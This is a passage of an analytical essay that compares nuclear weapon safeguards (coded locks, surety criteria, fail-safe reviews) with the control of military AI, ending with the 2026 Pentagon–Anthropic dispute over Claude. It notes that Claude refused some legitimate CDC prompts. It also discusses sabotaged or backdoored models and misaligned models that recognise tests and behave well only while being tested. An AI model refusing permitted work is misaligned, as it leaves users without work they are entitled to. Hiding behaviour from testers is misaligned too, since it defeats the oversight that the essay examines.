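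The generals also wanted to keep their independence. Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC in the 1950s, argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. By 1957 he was telling a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. His first argument was serious, and presidents accepted some of it when they delegated authority, but his plan to strike first on his own judgement is a good reason for having locks. Bellovin adds that many senior generals thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. He argues that they misread the order, because it was about the bases abroad.

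### A slow and uneven spread

The locks spread slowly even in Europe, where the case for them was strongest. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the shorter-range nuclear weapons there had no PAL, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The congressmen had feared almost exactly this in 1960. The department took about two more years to finish installing the locks. Some were mechanical, and mechanical locks still protected about half of the weapons in Europe in 1981.

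The US Navy stayed outside the scheme for longer. Its weapons at sea were unlikely to be captured, and no foreign troops had custody of them. Submarines are also hard to reach by radio, so their crews were the most likely to be without a code when they needed it. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew, and used PALs only for certain weapons when they came ashore. It added a coded control to its missile submarines in the late 1990s.

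Britain made the same argument and kept to it. In 2007 the BBC reported that British submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. According to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the defence ministry replied that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" to Trident, Britain's submarine-launched missile. Key people in a crew of 150 must coordinate a launch, and they must first be satisfied that the prime minister has given the order. The ministry said it tests and audits its controls, but would not describe them.

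A large crew is an obstacle to one deranged officer. It offers less protection if the whole crew is mistaken about the order, because each member then has the same reason to go along. The five failed checks at Minot showed that adding people helps little when they rely on one another. Britain accepted that risk so that its deterrent would still work if an attack destroyed London.

### Assertive and delegative control

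Most later writers describe this choice in the political scientist Peter Feaver's terms, which Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, explains as a spectrum. Control is more assertive the more political leaders keep nuclear matters in their own hands, and more delegative the more they pass authority to lower levels of command. Assertive control favours "never" because few people can start a launch, but it leaves the force exposed to decapitation, an attack on the leaders and their command centres. Delegative control favours "always", but it increases the number of people who might act wrongly.

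Minuteman before 1977 is hard to classify. Only the President and a few senior commanders had the authority to use it, which is close to the assertive end, but the crews always had the ability to use it, even in peacetime, and that ability could not have been delegated any further down. Vipin Narang distinguishes authority from ability in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019). He argues that every state gives up the ability to use its weapons at some point, whatever it does about authority, and that the useful question is when. By that measure the change in 1977 was large, even though the law and the chain of command stayed the same, because crews who had always held the ability now received it only with a launch order.

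Feaver's scheme also treats control as something leaders choose. He expected states with firm civilian control of the military to delegate more, but Arceneaux found the reverse in India and Pakistan, where the army with more political power secured the more delegative system. The United States had firm civilian control and a delegative arrangement, as Feaver would predict, but the match is misleading if McNamara's memory was accurate, because he thought he had chosen the opposite. The service that operated the weapons appears to have made the decision by leaving some wheels at zero.

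Some states have stronger reasons to favor delegation than SAC did. Narang (2020) notes that some cannot risk their nuclear force failing in the worst case, and may therefore loosen control as a crisis develops. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that when lower commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, escalation becomes more likely even if neither side has crossed the other's declared limits.

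### One missile or all of them

Simple arithmetic shows why the officers cared much more about missing codes than about faulty locks. The figures below are assumptions and do not describe the real force.

Suppose 1,000 missiles each have their own lock, and each lock independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open. The expected loss is one missile. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that every lock opens, and only about a 0.06 per cent chance that more than five fail. Planners can compensate by aiming a few spare missiles at the most important targets.

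Now suppose that the locks are perfect but the codes fail to arrive once in 1,000 times. The expected loss is again one missile, because there is a 1/1,000 chance of losing all 1,000. But it matters to a commander how many missiles could be lost at once. Faulty locks would almost always disable a handful at most, while missing codes would disable all 1,000. Spare missiles wouldn't help if the codes were missing, because they need the code too.

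An enemy can also make missing codes more likely by attacking headquarters and radio stations, whereas it can do little to make 1,000 separate locks stick. If an attack raised the chance of missing codes to one in ten, the expected loss would rise to 100 missiles, and the enemy might decide to risk a first strike. Even a mistaken hope of blocking the codes would weaken deterrence.

Keeping the code in every launch centre removes this danger but makes an unauthorised launch easier. If each of 100 launch centres had a one in 100,000 chance each year that somebody there would carry out an unauthorised launch because the code was at hand, the risk for the whole force would be about one in 1,000 each year, and about 1.5 per cent over fifteen years. That risk matters more than losing one missile out of 1,000 to a stuck lock, because a single unauthorised launch could start a nuclear war. SAC's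 officers spent their careers preparing to carry out a launch order, so it is understandable that they gave more thought to missiles failing to launch when ordered than to the small risk of an unauthorised launch.

An intermediate option is to let several headquarters send the code. If three can each send it, and an attack has a one in ten chance of silencing each of them, the chance of losing all three is one in 1,000. This holds only if the three fail independently, and an enemy who knows about them will try to hit them together. Each extra headquarters is also another place from which the code could leak.

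### Drones that lose their radio link

The twenty armed drones described earlier face a more ordinary form of the missing-code problem if they need a fresh authorisation for each attack. A broken receiver would stop one drone from attacking, and a jammed network would stop all twenty. No real nuclear attack has ever tested the American nuclear command system, but jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. Drone operators therefore have a more immediate reason than SAC had to want weapons that work without a code from outside.

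Drone units have less at stake than Strategic Air Command (SAC) did if an unlock code fails to arrive. A unit that can't unlock twenty drones may lose a battle or leave troops without cover, which is serious for the people involved. But the commander may have artillery or aircraft to use instead, and the failure doesn't leave the country open to a nuclear first strike. SAC's best argument for leaving the locks open was that it could not survive even one total failure. That argument is weaker for drone units because most of them could survive one.

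The obvious compromise is pre-delegation. Before take-off, a commander could authorise attacks on one kind of target, in one area, for a limited time, and the drones could continue within those limits after losing contact. Feaver and Geers wrote about nuclear and cyber weapons, but the advantages they list apply here. The commander can make the permission as narrow as the mission allows and take back control once the link returns. Feaver and Geers also thought the case was much stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to act and do less harm if they act wrongly. By that reasoning, the case is stronger for letting a drone act while jammed if it intercepts incoming missiles than if it hunts for vehicles.

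Their main objection to pre-delegation applies more strongly to drones. They write that the risks are tolerable provided commanders stay within the terms of their authority, and the nuclear services spend heavily to make sure they do. When a drone's communications are jammed, its software has to stay within those terms, and a sabotaged or misaligned model may not. Limits on time and area restrain such a model only if something other than the model enforces them.

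Even with its lock codes set to zeros, SAC had separate people in its launch crews, so one officer's breakdown did not spread to the next launch centre. The drones also lack this protection, because they share one model and its flaws. The whole drone force could therefore fail at once on either the "always" or the "never" side of the rule, while Minuteman could fail that way only on the "always" side.

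## How nuclear safeguards are checked

Nobody can test a nuclear safeguard under fully real conditions, because that would take an actual thief, mutiny or war. Instead, the United States flies test weapons that contain real arming, fuzing and firing components but can't produce a nuclear explosion. They look so much like live warheads that a separate programme exists to stop anyone from testing a live one by mistake. *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), the Department of Defense's nuclear safety manual until 2014, describes both the test weapons and this programme.

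A test flight shows whether the parts work together under that day's conditions, but not how a burning aircraft or a disloyal technician would affect them. The government relies on calculations, certificates, inspections and occasional outside reviews to check the safeguards against those dangers.

### Who sets the requirements and who checks them

The Department of Defense sets the safety requirements for each weapon, and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the warheads, has to meet them. The energy department also runs a parallel programme under its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009). A joint group reviews each finished design before the energy department certifies it.

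The armed service that will operate the weapon then examines the whole system, including the aircraft or missile, the support equipment and the software. The programme manager must give the data to someone else to analyse. Each service also has a surety group that studies its weapons and can restrict equipment that the energy department has already certified. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is separate from the services, supplies a member for every study. "Independent" in these manuals means independent of the designers, since nearly everyone involved works for one of the two departments responsible for the weapons.

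After a weapon enters service, any significant change to its equipment or procedures requires a new certificate before operations resume. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the services to inspect every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least once every 24 months, unless they obtain a waiver. They must also report each July which of their surety groups' recommendations are still open. *Chapter 24* of Title 10 of the US Code requires the officials responsible for delivery systems and nuclear command to report any shortfalls by 1 December of every even-numbered year, most recently 2026.

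The 2024 change that added digital intrusion to the standards takes effect only after the Department of Defense and the services have rewritten their lower-level instructions, so it will take time to reach the people who apply it.

The personnel reliability programme covers everyone who handles or controls access to a weapon. It also covers people with access to the sealed authenticators that crews use to check that an order is genuine. The rules for protecting the equipment that handles the codes are in a secret instruction. Screening has limits. In July 1989 a certified missile technician from the submarine Alaska, who would have helped carry out a launch order, murdered an elderly couple in their home. The Navy reviewed the technician's records and reportedly found nothing wrong with the screening.

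### The Walske criteria

American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Later that year Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits on accidental detonation mentioned earlier. The 1996 manual lists them with several related limits.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
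|---|---|
| Component failure in normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Component failure in an accident or other abnormal conditions | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 for a yield above four pounds of TNT |
| Missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bomb after the pre-arming signal, with the aircraft still in danger | 1 in 1,000 |

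The single-point limit covers accidents, such as dropping a bomb, that might set off the conventional explosive inside a warhead. The warhead's basic design must meet this limit without relying on any added safety device.

The limits loosen as the weapon gets closer to use. A warhead may spend decades in storage but only minutes in flight. By then someone has ordered it to explode, and extra barriers could prevent that, violating the "always" side of the always/never rule.

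The American surety criteria leave a small margin for error. If 5,000 weapons each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of an accidental detonation in normal conditions over all their lifetimes would be about one in 200,000. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command systems, overstates this when it describes American surety as leaving "no margin for error".

### What a clean test record can prove

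It is hard to know whether a weapon meets limits as strict as these. Suppose a safeguard fails with an unknown probability *p* each time engineers test it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95 per cent upper bound at the value of *p* for which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

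A hundred tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below one in 1,000. A claim of one in a million needs about three million such tests, which would take nearly six years at one a minute, day and night. At the same pace, a claim of one in a billion would take about 5,700 years. The true rate may be far below the limit these tests support, but testing alone can't show that.

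Engineers avoid running billions of tests by testing each safety barrier separately. Suppose an accident can happen only if three barriers all fail, and 3,000 tests of each barrier without a failure support a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion, and the engineers have run 9,000 tests instead of three billion.

The calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 is of a kind that defeats all three, the real risk is at least 10,000 times higher than calculated. Designers have physical reasons to expect some independence, since strong links and weak links respond to different things. But a crash can bring fire, crushing and stray current at the same time. *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (Department of Defense, 1996) acknowledged that credible combinations of abnormal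 conditions posed an additional risk and that their combined effects had not been extensively tested.

Sandia's early estimates of the risk of premature detonation drew on component failure data, circuit designs and intuition. At the time, no other agency produced comparable figures to check them against.

### Why deliberate misuse has no public number

The 3/*n* rule applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and a saboteur can choose other conditions.

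Suppose a device fails under one set of conditions in every million. A hundred thousand random tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Someone who knew those conditions could make the device fail every time, even if it had passed every test.

This is the main reason the standard against deliberate arming and launch has no public limit comparable to the Walske criteria. The chance of success depends on who tries, what they know and who helps them, and it changes as they learn about the defences. The department does study the problem, and its 1996 manual defines an "unauthorized launch analysis" of whatever could lead to unauthorised use, and a separate analysis for malfunctions, acts of God and human error. Secrecy is probably another reason there is no public limit, because nobody would believe a published figure without the reasoning behind it, and publishing that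 reasoning would reveal the weak spots. A secret figure may exist, but outsiders could not check it.

The "always" side, whether crews can carry out a valid launch order, is easier to measure. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command requires annual reporting on the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. Crews can repeat a launch drill many times, and they are trying to succeed, but no drill can sample the people who might try to launch a weapon without orders.

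### What outside reviewers have found

Without a number, the government depends on people who look for weaknesses. In February 1990 directors of the weapons laboratories raised doubts about the safety of some weapons in the arsenal, and that May the Washington Post brought the problem to public attention. The House Armed Services Committee turned to a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell. The panel was outside the programme but had experience of it, since one member, John Foster, had once run the weapons laboratory at Livermore.

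By the time *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) was published in December, the government had temporarily taken a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, off the bombers on alert and was modifying some nuclear artillery shells. The fear was that an accident could scatter dangerous amounts of plutonium or even produce a nuclear yield. These weapons were already in service, so the surety programme had not settled whether they were safe.

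The next review covered unauthorised use as well as accidents. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set it up at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, and former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led it. The fullest public account is *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that Nunn co-chairs. The committee had to consider both sides of the always/never rule. It heard from experts outside government, used red teams (groups asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and considered dissent from its study groups' results.

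*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, most of which are still secret. The best-documented result is the coded control on missile submarines, which the Navy had long resisted. NTI found official documents from 1994 and 1995 that contain the plan, and secondary sources that date its completion to 1996 or 1997.

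The committee also studied devices that could destroy a weapon after a mistaken launch, first for long-range and cruise missiles and later for short-range missiles and bombs. But an enemy who gained control of such a device could use it to stop a genuine attack. Very little is public about what the committee recommended or how the Pentagon responded.

Reviews can also lose their effect. A task force led by retired general Larry Welch examined the mistaken Minot flight of 2007. Its report has a section on "declining focus" in the nuclear enterprise and reprints excerpts of outside reports from 1995 and 1998.

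Congress ordered another failsafe review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, and told the Pentagon to model it on Kirkpatrick's. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the aim was to find safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including a launch in response to a false warning. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. No public version of the findings appears to exist as of December 2026, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers concluded about AI or whether anyone has acted on their advice.

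Checks on the command system's computers are also largely secret. Breaking Defense reported that federal law requires an annual assessment, which is classified. In 2019, the Pentagon's test office revealed only that a special review had led to "a significant increase in focus". That wording suggests the reviewers found something worrying.

NTI now encourages other nuclear-armed states to hold their own reviews, and argues that they can do so without a treaty or negotiations. In February 2026, according to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, 75 senior figures called on all of those states to strengthen their safeguards. Such reviews are politically easier than arms control, but they don't require any state to show another what it found or fixed.

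### Models with too many inputs to list

The signal that operates a strong link has 24 bits, so engineers can list all of the roughly 16.8 million patterns the switch might receive. Nobody can list or test every input to a model that recognises targets, because even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that software meets a stated specification, can cover every input at once, but nobody has an exact specification of what a tank looks like.

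Testers have to sample. If the twenty drones described earlier each fly one trial mission without attacking the wrong target, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 15 per cent on the chance of a wrong attack per mission. Even that bound is optimistic, because the drones share one model. If all twenty see the same convoy in the same light, the testers learn little more than they would from one flight.

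Running three million missions may be practical in simulation, but the bound then applies only to missions like the simulated ones. In real missions, an enemy will camouflage vehicles in ways the programmers didn't think of, and the weather may also differ from what they simulated.

Random testing is even less effective against sabotage. If a backdoor responds to one picture in a billion, three million random tests would have about a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it, while the saboteur would know which picture to use. A misaligned model could also defeat the sampling by recognising tests and behaving well only during them.

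Nuclear rules require a new certificate after any significant change. This is manageable for a warhead that stays much the same for decades, but harder for an AI model that its developers retrain every month. Each retrained version is a different system, and the old version's clean record doesn't automatically apply to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes more realistic trials, in which testers would use data relevant to the actual deployment, observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and have red teams attack the model and its operators together. The results would be more relevant to real use, but they would not give a probability of sabotage, because a different red team, or the same one with more time, might find a weakness that the test missed.

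The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which specialists in AI and nuclear policy found that testing lagged behind the development of uses for AI. One policy option drawn from the meeting was a testing regime designed specifically for AI in nuclear-related systems.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

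In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, whatever technology each state uses. They think a promise to keep humans in control is too weak on its own, since people may trust a faulty system or fail to notice its errors.

The model is civil nuclear regulation, which in its early American form told reactor builders which safety features to install. Regulators began to calculate how likely each chain of failures was after a 1975 study of reactor accidents, and increasingly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a rule that requires a parachute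 to open above 5,000 feet but lets the maker choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

For nuclear command, the method starts with an event such as an AI system reporting an attack that isn't happening. Analysts estimate the probability that each later safeguard fails to catch the error, then multiply these probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a false report occurs once a year. Backup systems miss one in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 1,000 of the reports that reach them. The risk is then one in ten million per year, which is the proposed limit. If operators come to trust the system and miss one false report in five, the risk is twenty times higher. If the backup system uses the same model, its errors may not be independent of the first system's, in which case multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result.

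The historical record is too short to confirm that the risk of an accidental nuclear launch is as low as one in ten million per year. No accidental launch is known to have occurred in the 81 years since 1945. If each year counts as one independent trial, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent per year. Supporting a figure as low as one in ten million would take about thirty million years without an accidental launch. Analysts would have to rely on their estimates for each step, and they have the least data on the steps that involve people in a nuclear crisis.

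Reactor regulators have much more operating experience to learn from, and critics still dispute their risk studies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, objected that the studies assumed plants always followed the safety rules, although more than a thousand violations were found each year. The studies also assumed that designs had no flaws and that workers made far fewer mistakes than they really did. Secret command systems are likely to have the same problems, and fewer critics can notice them.

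After the Fukushima disaster, a study for the US National Academy of Sciences found that designing reactors to withstand a fixed list of accidents had failed, because Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl all began with events outside the list. The study, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International, recommended more use of risk assessment. A rule that only requires a human in the loop may have a similar weakness, since it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the human would catch an error.

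Saltini and Pan accept much of the criticism. They say that risk assessment deals poorly with human and organisational failings, and they would keep layers of backup as well as the limit. They also concede that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may decide that even one in ten million is too high. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

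Rigid rules about AI would be very hard to verify, and a calculated probability of an accident would be no easier, since a rival would need to see inside the command system to check it. Calculating the probability looks most useful within one government, for comparing two designs and finding the step on which each depends. Even there, it covers only accidents. Someone who plants a false warning can choose the moment when the operators are least likely to question it, so an estimate based on the operators' average performance would be much too low.

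## Locks and models made by someone else

American laboratories could check nuclear locks closely because they had designed them. A government that gets a lock or an AI model from someone else will find it harder to check, because the supplier may have left in a kill switch (a means of disabling the system) that only the supplier controls. Some kill switches work remotely, and the user may not know they exist. Pakistani officials worried that American nuclear locks might contain one. In 2026 the Pentagon raised a similar worry about Claude, the language model it used from the American company Anthropic.

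### Telling Moscow and guiding Paris

A state has good reason to want its rivals' nuclear weapons locked, because a mutinous officer on the other side could start a war that neither government wants. But explaining how to lock a warhead may also reveal how to build a better one. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States handled this dilemma.

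Ding argues that the complexity of a technology decides whether a state can share it safely. If a safeguard is simple, a capable state can build its own version from little more than the idea. If it is complex, the recipient needs detailed designs and long conversations with the engineers, who never write down much of what they know. Those conversations can reveal secrets, so the supplier has to trust the recipient.

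The Soviet case fits this well. The first electromechanical locks were switches that needed a four-digit number. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered the locks for Europe, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them at an arms control conference in Michigan, where Soviet officials were likely to take notice. Many accounts add that Washington offered the technology more directly in 1971. The Soviet Union did build its own coded controls, but this is weak evidence that the American hints caused it to, because Soviet leaders watched their generals closely and may have wanted locks anyway. Since Moscow built its own, it had no American hardware to search for a hidden switch.

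France got more help. Richard Ullman, a Princeton scholar, revealed in a 1989 article in Foreign Policy that American officials had been secretly assisting the French weapons programme since the early 1970s. American law restricted the sharing of weapon secrets, so the two sides used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

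A scientist who only ever answers "not that way" can still teach a great deal. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of designs still under consideration, so twenty well-chosen questions could in principle identify one design from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), though real questions are less efficient.

This method had a large advantage for the buyer because the French built every part of their own safeguards, which gave the Americans no opportunity to install a switch. But the French had to show their designs to a foreign government and rely on it to answer honestly. An adviser could have done harm without touching any hardware by keeping quiet about a bad design.

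France fits Ding's argument less well than the Soviet Union does, because the help it received went well beyond a simple idea. The argument still works if trust can make up for complexity, since France was an ally. American and Russian weapons laboratories also cooperated on warhead safety and security in the 1990s, under an agreement signed in 1994. By then, their scientists had spent years getting to know one another.

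### China, Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

China asked for help with locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. By then the newest locks were far more sophisticated than a four-digit switch, so the refusal fits Ding's argument.

The cases differed in more than complexity. Relations between American and Chinese weapons scientists were young, and allegations of Chinese espionage damaged them badly at the end of the decade. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. The two countries did cooperate in those fields. A government that distrusted China might have refused to cooperate on warheads even if the locks had been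 simple, so we can't tell from a single refusal which reason mattered more.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or disloyal insiders might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and they debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use. Some officials worried about the law and about how much Pakistan would learn, and Pakistan had doubts too. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training. Harold Agnew, the physicist who had suggested the electronic lock after visiting a German airfield, thought the secrecy was nonsense and wanted to help any country that acquired nuclear weapons to control them.

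Pakistan suspected that American technology in its warheads might contain a secret kill switch. Nobody has published evidence that the United States planned one, but American assurances could not rule it out, and the suspicion was reasonable because the United States had tried to stop Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. Pakistan might have discovered such a switch only when its weapons failed in a war with India. Pakistani officials have since said that they developed their own coded controls, which outsiders cannot check.

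Ding's complexity argument explains American caution better than Pakistani caution, but complexity also affects the buyer. A supplier has to reveal more to explain a complex device, and a buyer has more places to search for a hidden function. To satisfy Pakistan, the Americans would have had to let its engineers take the lock apart and understand every component, which is what the Americans feared. A simple mechanical lock might have suited both sides, though it would have given weaker protection against a determined thief.

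### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, including about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. Ukraine could not use the weapons because Russia kept the codes and the command system.

Under an agreement that the former Soviet republics signed in Minsk that December, the Russian President needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using the weapons. Ukraine's veto depended on Russia keeping its word, because Russia had codes that worked without Ukraine's cooperation and it is doubtful that Ukraine had any technical means of enforcing the agreement.

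Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Historians still argue about whether it could have gained operational control of the arsenal if it had kept it. A lock mainly delays whoever holds the weapon, and a government can wait much longer than a thief who expects armed guards within the hour. Even so, Ukraine's case shows what Pakistan feared, that a country can guard, maintain and pay for a weapon while someone else decides whether it works.

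### Should the United States help China make its AI safer?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the nuclear locks as a precedent for sharing safety technology with competitors, which the United States may want to do to protect itself. A Chinese model that escaped its developers' control could harm Americans, just as a stolen Soviet warhead could have. RAND also uses the locks to argue for starting cooperation early, since scientists who have already worked together cooperate more easily when something urgent comes up.

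The argument against helping with safety is that it may also improve capabilities, since the two are often hard to separate in AI. Training a model on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A method that makes a model follow orders more reliably would also make a better military model. American researchers might also give away sensitive information, because explaining how to protect a model can reveal weaknesses in their own.

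RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and talk about risk management protocols and incident reporting. The United States did something similar with the Soviet Union in 1962, when it described an idea and left the Soviets to build it. RAND's approach also avoids Pakistan's problem, since a reporting procedure can't contain hidden code the way a rival's monitoring software might.

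But protocols are a much weaker safeguard than a PAL. The coded lock restrained soldiers whether or not they knew the policy behind it, while a procedure for reporting incidents works only if people choose to follow it. The procedure also does not give a Chinese laboratory any way to control a model that it cannot already control. The comparison also assumes that there is a working safeguard to share. The PAL did a narrow job that engineers understood, but methods for keeping AI models aligned are still imperfect everywhere.

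Cooperation is also hard to maintain. NTI reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, an older and more settled subject than AI. American and Chinese experts still met unofficially in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Two restrictions on Claude

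The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic, an American supplier, for about two years when the two quarreled. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. Her account of the facts rests largely on points neither side disputed.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed uses including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

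That autumn the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

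Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

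The government had a serious argument about authority. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs "full access" to models it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the President and the department rather than to a technology company. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for the use of force, not a company's executives. A rule that seems sensible to those executives in peacetime might stop a commander from defending troops against a swarm of drones. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department's position, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty if it supplies software a mission depends on and keeps control over lawful uses.

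Anthropic also had a serious argument. It knew the model's failures better than its customer did, and a manufacturer can warn against a use of its product without taking command. Amodei's public statement accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two uses Anthropic ruled out could also go badly wrong even if they were lawful, because a law that permits an autonomous attack doesn't help the software recognise the right target.

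### What the department said a supplier could do

A dispute over contract terms would not normally make a company a supply chain risk, so the department needed to argue that Anthropic might interfere with the software itself. It did so in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Disabling Claude would be like using Pakistan's kill switch, and a backdoor would be like the altered recognition model in the drone example.

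Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If he described the meeting correctly, a commander would have good reason to object, because the company might not answer, just as Strategic Air Command had worried that codes might not arrive during an attack. As Lin noted, however, Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy through the software, so a commander who ignored the policy would break a contract but could still use the model without waiting for a code.

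Two incidents were cited as evidence of how Anthropic might behave. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests malice. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

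The first incident is more relevant to the technical question than the second. It shows that a supplier's training decisions or added safeguards can stop a model from doing legitimate work, even when nobody intends it, and that users notice such refusals, at least in everyday use.

### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic submitted a declaration in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work, said that the company supplied a finished model to the department or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not access the model, change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

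On drift, the answer was that a deployed model is static, so its behaviour doesn't degrade by itself. Anthropic updates it by training a new model that replaces it completely, rather than by patching it like ordinary software. Before the replacement, cloud companies and the department run security tests and evaluate the new model on tasks that resemble real work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations.

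The department offered nothing to rebut the evidence about access, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the department's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that it was worried Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" replacement.

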